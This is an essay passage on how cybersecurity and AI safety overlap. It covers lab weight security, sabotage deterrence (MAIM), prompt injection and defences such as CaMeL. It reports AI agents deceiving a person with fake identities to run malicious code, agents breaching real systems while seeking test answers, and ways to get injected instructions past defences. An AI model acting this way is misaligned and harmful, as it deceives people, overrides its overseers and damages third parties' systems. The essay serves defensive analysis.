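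Developers may also treat a security standard as permission to proceed. Anthropic now expects to start training in January if its safeguards are good enough, though without the standard it would have started in November. A company could meet the part of the standard that is easy to check, such as how many people can access the weights, and be too lenient in judging whether its model is aligned.

A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai treats Anthropic's positions on safety and cybersecurity as a way to strengthen its place in the market. The motive doesn't change how well the model weights are protected, but if Chinese officials see American security mainly as a means of staying ahead, they will be less inclined to agree to joint limits. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that a company racing to lead on both capability and safety draws others into both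 races. On that view, securing the leader's models does not solve the main problem, which is the racing itself.

The concern about secrecy is harder to dismiss, because the measures that keep spies out also keep outsiders from seeing what a laboratory is doing. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. According to thezvi, the evaluators are getting less than that, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. If research is split up so that few employees know the whole of it, fewer people will be able to notice something alarming and report it.

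The best reply is to vet the evaluators as strictly as staff and let them in. Good security could even help evaluators, since a company that logs every use of its model's weights can show them how the weights have been used. Some secrecy between competitors may also be useful. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, mathematically models teams that can move faster by neglecting safety. In the model, the danger rises as teams learn more about one another's capabilities, because a team that can see a rival close behind has more reason to neglect safety. This is a reason to keep a model's capabilities secret from competitors, but it doesn't justify withholding safety information from inspectors.

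### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists think that laboratories' vulnerability to sabotage could discourage a race to superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, make this case in *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025. They argue that no great power would let a rival build a superintelligence unopposed, because the rival might use it to dominate everyone else or lose control of it. A threatened state would sabotage the project first, and because each side knows this, neither should make an all-out attempt. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

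The sabotage could start with spying and covert tampering, escalate to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and end with missile strikes. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think sabotage is easy enough that the stand-off already exists. To keep it stable, they suggest that states make clear what would provoke them, build data centres far from cities and allow some inspection. They also want weights protected from terrorists. This protection is compatible with MAIM at SL3, since a laboratory at that level would stop most criminals but not a leading state. The two conflict at SL5, because such a laboratory is meant to withstand the operations that MAIM relies on.

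If better security stops a rival from hacking an AI project, the rival's response depends on how likely it thinks the project is to produce a hostile superintelligence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rival counts that outcome as a loss of 100 and puts its chance at 20%. A cyberattack would halve the chance but might provoke retaliation, a risk the rival counts as a loss of 2. A missile strike would cut the chance by nine tenths but might start a war, a risk it counts as a loss of 15. The cyberattack is worth 10 − 2 = 8 to the rival and the strike 18 − 15 = 3, so it chooses the cyberattack. If hacking no longer works, the strike is still better than doing nothing. But if the rival puts the chance at only 10%, a strike is worth 9 − 15 = −6, so it does nothing, and the project is no longer restrained by hacking.

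With these figures, the rival strikes once it puts the chance above about one in six. Striking a country with nuclear weapons would have much worse consequences for the rival, so strong cybersecurity would usually remove the restraint, and would provoke a physical attack only from a nearly desperate rival. Cybersecurity never removes the threat entirely, because a data centre is a large building that depends on power lines and cooling equipment.

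Critics of MAIM doubt that the threat would restrain anyone. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND object to the nuclear comparison. Nuclear deterrence threatens to punish an attack, while MAIM threatens to strike a country for what it might be about to build, which is closer to preventive war. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that states would need clearer warning lines, set well before an AI starts rapidly improving itself. Jason Ross Arnold points out in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that a state might miss a rival's breakthrough, or attack because of one that never happened. Better laboratory security would make both mistakes more likely. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered the critics in *AI Deterrence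 Is Our Best Option* (2025), arguing that the alternatives are worse.

Past sabotage also gives little reason to expect that an attack would delay a rival for long. Stuxnet, the best-known case, delayed Iran's nuclear programme without stopping it. Slayton puts the delay at under three months, while US officials estimated 18 months to two years. An AI developer with backup copies of its weights and spare data centres might recover quickly, so a rival would have to keep attacking to slow it for long.

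All this makes MAIM a poor reason to leave a laboratory insecure. The weaknesses that would let a state sabotage a model would usually let it steal the model too, and then two projects would pose a risk instead of one. But the critics' objections also apply to anyone who hopes to build a superintelligence behind strong defences without alarming other countries. Inspection and advance warning would therefore be useful even if nobody could hack the laboratory.

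### Countries that can lose access

The race also affects who gets the best tools for defence. American firms got early access to Mythos Preview, which helped them a good deal by Mosk's comparison, while Chinese firms got none. Friendly countries can lose access too. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce, apparently concerned about hacking, ordered Anthropic to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including those living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone.

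The order came on 12 June and the models became available again on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). *Sovereign by necessity?* describes how businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts. American defenders also lost access for those 19 days, while attackers who used other models were unaffected.

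The immediate harm was probably small, because most intrusions still exploit basic failings that can be fixed without a leading model. The effect on the race could last longer, because a government that has lost its access overnight has a reason to build its own models or pay someone else to, and each additional developer makes an agreement to slow down harder to reach. Few countries can afford to compete, though. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for leading AI systems, and the cost of the most advanced models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year.

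*Sovereign by necessity?* recommends cheaper protection: negotiated guarantees of access, regional computing centres, investment in basic security, and open-weight models that a country can run on its own machines. Nobody can switch those models off from abroad, but they are weaker. In July, British and American government testers tried Moonshot's Kimi K3 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. The gap may be smaller for routine defensive work, such as checking settings or reading logs.

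Countries with the best models have their own reasons to share the security benefits, since a worm or a misaligned AI could take over badly protected computers in any country and use them against the rest. Customers everywhere can install a patch from Microsoft or Google, but a water company in Kenya has to fix its own settings. Wider access does give more people the chance to leak or misuse a model, as Anthropic's contractors did with Mythos Preview. Governments could limit that risk by having a trusted team run the model on an ally's code and networks and hand over only the fixes, at least for the few months before open-weight models catch up.

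## Where cybersecurity and AI safety research overlap

Cybersecurity protects systems from deliberate attacks by people, while AI safety research tries to prevent harmful behaviour by the AI system itself, whether or not anyone is attacking it. Both fields deal with problems like the one that led OpenAI to pause in the summer of 2026. The pause was a response to the company's own models rather than to an outside attacker, but many of the remedies came from ordinary computer security.

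### Attackers and accidents

In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) explain the difference between safety and security with a message that Alice sends to Bob over a noisy line. Alice adds a checksum, a short number calculated from the message, and Bob repeats the calculation to detect accidental errors. The checksum doesn't stop Eve, who can change the message and calculate a new checksum. Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key to detect Eve's changes. By the same reasoning, a self-driving car that drives well until someone hacks it is safe but insecure, while a medical AI can keep its data secure and still be unsafe because it gives biased advice.

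People use the terms "security" and "safety" loosely. The *International AI Safety Report* counts malicious use as a safety problem, while the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) treats security and safety as complementary parts of one framework. Security and safety failures can also cause each other. A hacked car may crash, and a model that treats everything it reads as reliable is easier to attack.

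A misaligned AI does not fit the distinction between safety and security well. Lin and colleagues put misaligned objectives under safety, because nobody intended the harm. But an AI that hides what it is doing is more like an attacker than an accidental fault. In August 2026 The Indian Express reported that an agent in one of AISI's tests had used fake online identities to pose as a human and get a person's approval to run malicious code on a live website. Nobody had told it to do that. A check designed only to catch accidental errors would be little use against such an agent.

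Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists the institute's priorities as weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud, and rules out work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute has continued to study how models behave when nobody is attacking them, although its new name suggests a shift in focus from harmful model behaviour to malicious people. Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, said the work would not change.

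### Methods that carry over

Security engineers begin with threat modelling, which means working out who might misuse a system and how. *Security Mindset*, a forum post by someone who had attacked and defended computers for a living since 2000, describes a simple version in which the development team had to write at least three "abuser stories" for every new feature, such as a customer who pays minus $100 in the hope of a refund. The exercise works for AI too. If a shop lets an agent issue refunds, a customer might falsely claim that a manager has approved one. The agent might also discover that refunding everybody raises its satisfaction score, which is a safety problem even without an attacker.

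Companies pay outsiders to attack their systems, and AI developers do the same with their models. Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* reports that CREST, a non-profit body, has launched a standard for firms that sell such tests. A test helps only if the client fixes the cause of the problems found. *Security Mindset* describes reporting the same website flaw to one organisation every year because the staff there kept blocking the latest example instead of removing the flaw.

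Least privilege is probably the easiest principle to transfer from cybersecurity to AI safety. In *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony to a US House subcommittee, Meserole (2026) warned about agents that can read private data, read text from strangers and send messages to the outside world. An attacker can use an agent with all three abilities to steal the data, so he suggested that no single agent should have all three in risky uses. A law firm could, for instance, let an agent read clients' emails and draft replies but leave the sending to a person. This restriction makes the agent less useful, but it works whether a stranger has tricked the agent or the agent has gone wrong by itself.

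Employers have long had to guard against staff who misuse access they legitimately hold. In its interim advice on agents, the NCSC recommends some of the same precautions, including monitoring an agent as an organisation would a user and being able to stop it immediately. Harshil Parikh of the security company Checkmarx compares deploying an agent to taking on a user who works nights and weekends and never asks permission. Unlike an agent, a person has references an employer can check and may be deterred from theft by fear of prison. But a company can record everything an agent does and run it again under the same conditions, which it can't do with an employee.

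Incident reporting lets organisations learn from each other's failures. Shortly after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic said it had reviewed more than 141,000 of its own hacking tests and found three in which its models had got into the systems of real organisations, according to The Indian Express. Both companies disclosed these incidents voluntarily, but Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that Britain wants to amend a cybersecurity bill so that serious AI incidents and near misses come to light. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI* quotes Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, who objects that the measure is only under consideration and might apply to the victims of an incident but not to AI companies. A rule that left out AI companies would miss most near misses, since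 a company's own logs are often the only record of them.

### When a model mistakes text for an order

Prompt injection occurs when an AI agent mistakes text it reads for instructions. For example, an employee might ask an AI assistant to summarise the day's email, and the assistant might forward the whole inbox to a stranger because one of the messages told it to. This is a security problem because someone planted the text, and a safety problem because the model fails to distinguish whose instructions it should follow.

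Prompt injection works because the model receives the user's request and the emails as one continuous stream of text. Willison (2025), the programmer who named the problem, writes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that nobody knows a reliable way to make a model follow instructions in one part of that stream while safely treating the rest as data.

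Many developers have tried to filter out prompt injections, often with a second model trained on past attacks. But an attacker can keep rewording a request until one version gets through. If a filter catches 99% of injections and its mistakes are independent, an attacker who tries 300 different ones has about a 95% chance of getting at least one through. An attacker who learns from each failure should need fewer attempts. Willison therefore calls 99% a failing grade in security, though it would be an excellent score in most uses of AI.

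Early tests missed this weakness because researchers often used a fixed list of attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) examined two simple defences, one that marks which text the model should trust and one that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but attacks that adapted to the defence succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. More elaborate defences have done little better. *AutoPI* (2026) notes that adaptive attackers beat most of twelve defences more than 90% of the time, although researchers had originally reported almost no successful attacks against most of them.

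The models themselves have become more resistant to prompt injection. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model tested, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacking AI could make 150 attempts, and 66% when the attacker had the largest budget. That is a large improvement on defences that fail nearly every time, but a company still could not safely trust its bank account to an agent that a persistent attacker can hijack about a third of the time.

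### Limiting the damage by design

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, limits what an attack can do instead of trying to recognise it. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder. A "privileged" model receives only this request, not the email, and writes a short program to fetch the email, extract the address and send the reminder. A "quarantined" model reads the email and extracts the address, but it has no tools, so nothing hidden in the email can make it send or delete anything.

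Willison had proposed this division in 2023, but DeepMind's researchers found that the email could still trick the quarantined model into returning the attacker's address instead of Bob's. CaMeL therefore applies least privilege to data. It runs the program in software that records where each piece of data came from. Before the reminder goes out, the software applies a rule, such as allowing messages only to known contacts, and asks the user about any other recipient.

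CaMeL blocks nearly all attacks in most tests, but the agent often fails to finish its work. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives an early figure of 67% for tasks completed on AgentDojo, a standard set of office, banking and travel tasks. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the rival system that the paper proposes.

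Some of CaMeL's protection may come from agents stopping early. *MetaPermit* (2026) counted 5,581 attacks that CaMeL resisted without completing the user's task. In 4,706 of these, the agent stopped after at most two actions. The model in that test often failed to write a program that CaMeL could run, so a model that was better at programming might have finished more of the tasks.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for that explanation. On industrial tasks that several agents perform together, CaMeL reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. If the trend continues, this reduction will keep shrinking as models improve.

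Peters-Gill and colleagues also found a way around CaMeL. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, CaMeL reduced successful attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%. In every attack that still succeeded, a properly protected agent put text from a website or database into a message to a second agent, which treated the message as a request from its user and obeyed the attacker's hidden instructions. No attack succeeded when the researchers made agents send instructions and outside data separately, but they did not adapt their attacks to this defence. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any protection, though the researchers warn against concluding that it is immune.

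CaMeL's guarantee depends on the setting. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted its design to agents that type commands into a computer and found no clear reduction in successful attacks, though the adaptation may explain that result. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) had more success with agents that click through ordinary programs. The planning model can't see the screen, so it must write out in advance what to do in every situation it expects. Agents built this way kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could not add steps to the plan but could sometimes choose which ones the agent followed, for instance by disguising an advertisement as a cookie notice that the agent already planned to click.

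A simpler defence than CaMeL may suit some companies better. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), 2.5% of attacks succeeded against CaMeL and 7.5% against PromptArmor, compared with 17.5% with no defence. The agent completed 27.5% of its tasks with CaMeL and 90% with PromptArmor. These percentages are all multiples of 2.5, which suggests about 40 cases, so PromptArmor may have let through only two more attacks than CaMeL. A company whose agent books meeting rooms would reasonably choose PromptArmor, but one whose agent makes payments has more reason to accept CaMeL's lower completion rate, because an attacker will keep trying.

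CaMeL also requires someone to write the rules and respond to its approval requests. Willison worries that people who get too many requests will approve them all. The rules are also the design's only check on the privileged model. If that model were misaligned, it could write a harmful program even without an attacker.

### Where the comparison breaks down

In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) notes that several independent defences, including CaMeL, have trouble with such requests. These defences work by preventing the agent from following instructions in outside text, but here the user wants it to follow them. To tell a legitimate instruction from a malicious one, the agent would have to know what the user would approve of.

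Programmers can often specify what a program should do, and sometimes prove that it does so, but nobody has a complete specification of good behaviour for an AI model. A rule that an assistant must never deceive anyone would stop it from helping to plan a surprise party, and each exception creates new borderline cases. Developers therefore teach models largely through examples and general principles, and can't be sure what a model will do in a situation that neither covers.

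Repairs to AI models are also less reliable than repairs to ordinary software. The patch for Heartbleed checked the length of a visitor's message, so no rewording could trigger the flaw again. A developer who trains a model to refuse a dangerous request makes small changes to a vast number of weights, and the model may still comply if the request is written in another language or as part of a story. The developer can test many variations but has no single line of code to inspect. Lin and colleagues add that a fix for one weakness can introduce another.

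Software engineers faced something similar before they understood their flaws well. The organisation that failed the same test every year kept adding more complicated filters for malicious text that visitors typed into its website. The proper fix was to convert the text into a form that browsers display but never run. *Security Mindset* describes how its writer eventually found ways to rule out whole classes of flaws, but only for about 80% of those in web applications. CaMeL is a fix of this kind for part of prompt injection. It works because ordinary software around the model provides the guarantee, and no comparable fix exists for a model's goals or its judgement of a situation.

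### The dispute over the security mindset

People in security often assume that if something can fail, someone will make it fail. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI will probably be disastrous, wants alignment researchers to think this way too. His dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (MIRI, 2017) uses the example of a computer that stores its users' passwords. An ordinarily careful engineer adds more and more protection around the password file. Someone with a security mindset dislikes having to assume that nobody can read the file, and looks for a way to check passwords without storing them.

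*Security Mindset* argues from experience that systems don't become secure by accident. A designer has to plan for each kind of failure, and most don't. Even after decades of practice, probably only a few substantial programs could go a year without anyone finding a flaw if the reward for finding one were a million dollars. Alignment is presumably much harder than writing such a program, and developers may not get to learn from repeated disasters. The retailer TJX's share price soon recovered after one of the largest data breaches in history, but an alignment failure could cause human extinction, which is irreversible.

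In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, AI researcher Quintin Pope sees no reason why intuitions from computer security should predict how hard alignment is, since most human endeavours are not like computer security. An attacker studies a defence to find its weak point, whereas the process that trains an AI follows fixed mathematical rules. Pope thinks suspicion would be a terrible way to raise children with good values, and that training an AI to have good values also involves no opponent. He accepts that a misaligned AI would be an opponent once it existed, and that the security mindset would then be appropriate.

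The disagreement is therefore mostly about how often training produces such an AI. Pope is right that the high rate of flaws in software is weak evidence about this, since part of the reason software fails so often is that skilled people are paid to break it. Security culture also exaggerates some dangers, because consultants suffer for missing a real attack but rarely for warning of one that never comes.

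An AI system can exploit a weakness without being hostile. Training strengthens whatever earns a high score, including methods the developers never thought of. The Indian Express reports that in the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents were seeking the answers to a hacking test they were taking. They were apparently trying to do well on the test, not to harm OpenAI, but the gap in the test environment mattered just as much as if they had meant harm. The security mindset therefore seems a good guide to building tests, setting permissions and choosing what to reward, though it is a poor guide to the probability of catastrophe.

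### Does money for security also pay for safety?

Governments are finding it easier to fund security. In September 2026 it emerged that an OpenAI model had hacked an Australian government health statistics website during training, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. A month later Britain's budget gave AISI another £120 million, in addition to its annual funding of about £66 million, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. The equivalent US agency gets $10 million a year. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists another £40 million for a unit to investigate incidents caused by rogue agents, and £154 million to strengthen cyber defences.

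Some of this money clearly serves safety. AISI runs an alignment research fund that had £27 million by February 2026 and had chosen 60 projects in eight countries, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million. Few people would guess from the institute's name that it funds alignment research, and a future minister could decide that it shouldn't.

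For other spending, it helps to ask whether the work would still be useful if the AI went wrong with no attacker involved. Secure test environments, detailed logs and a reliable way to shut agents down would be. So would the new unit for rogue agents, if it publishes what it learns. Teaching office staff to recognise phishing would not, though it may be worth paying for anyway. *Budget Bytes* (2026), from techUK, describes a package of more than £415 million as spending on AI security, but £165 million of it is for protection against biological threats, which are a different risk.

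Most security professionals work for organisations that want protection from ransomware, data leaks and fines, and few have a reason to think about misaligned AI. One who leaves a bank to build test environments at an AI laboratory brings skills that alignment researchers often lack, and the bank can probably hire a replacement. An alignment researcher who leaves to build prompt-injection filters for company chatbots is harder to replace, because the field is small and customers don't pay for most of its work. Funders who care about catastrophic risk should therefore be more eager to draw people from security into safety than from safety into security.

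Treating AI as a security matter can also keep safety researchers from studying it. The Trump administration blocked testing bodies outside the United States from examining the leading American models, according to Infosecurity Magazine, and AISI could resume its tests only in autumn 2026.
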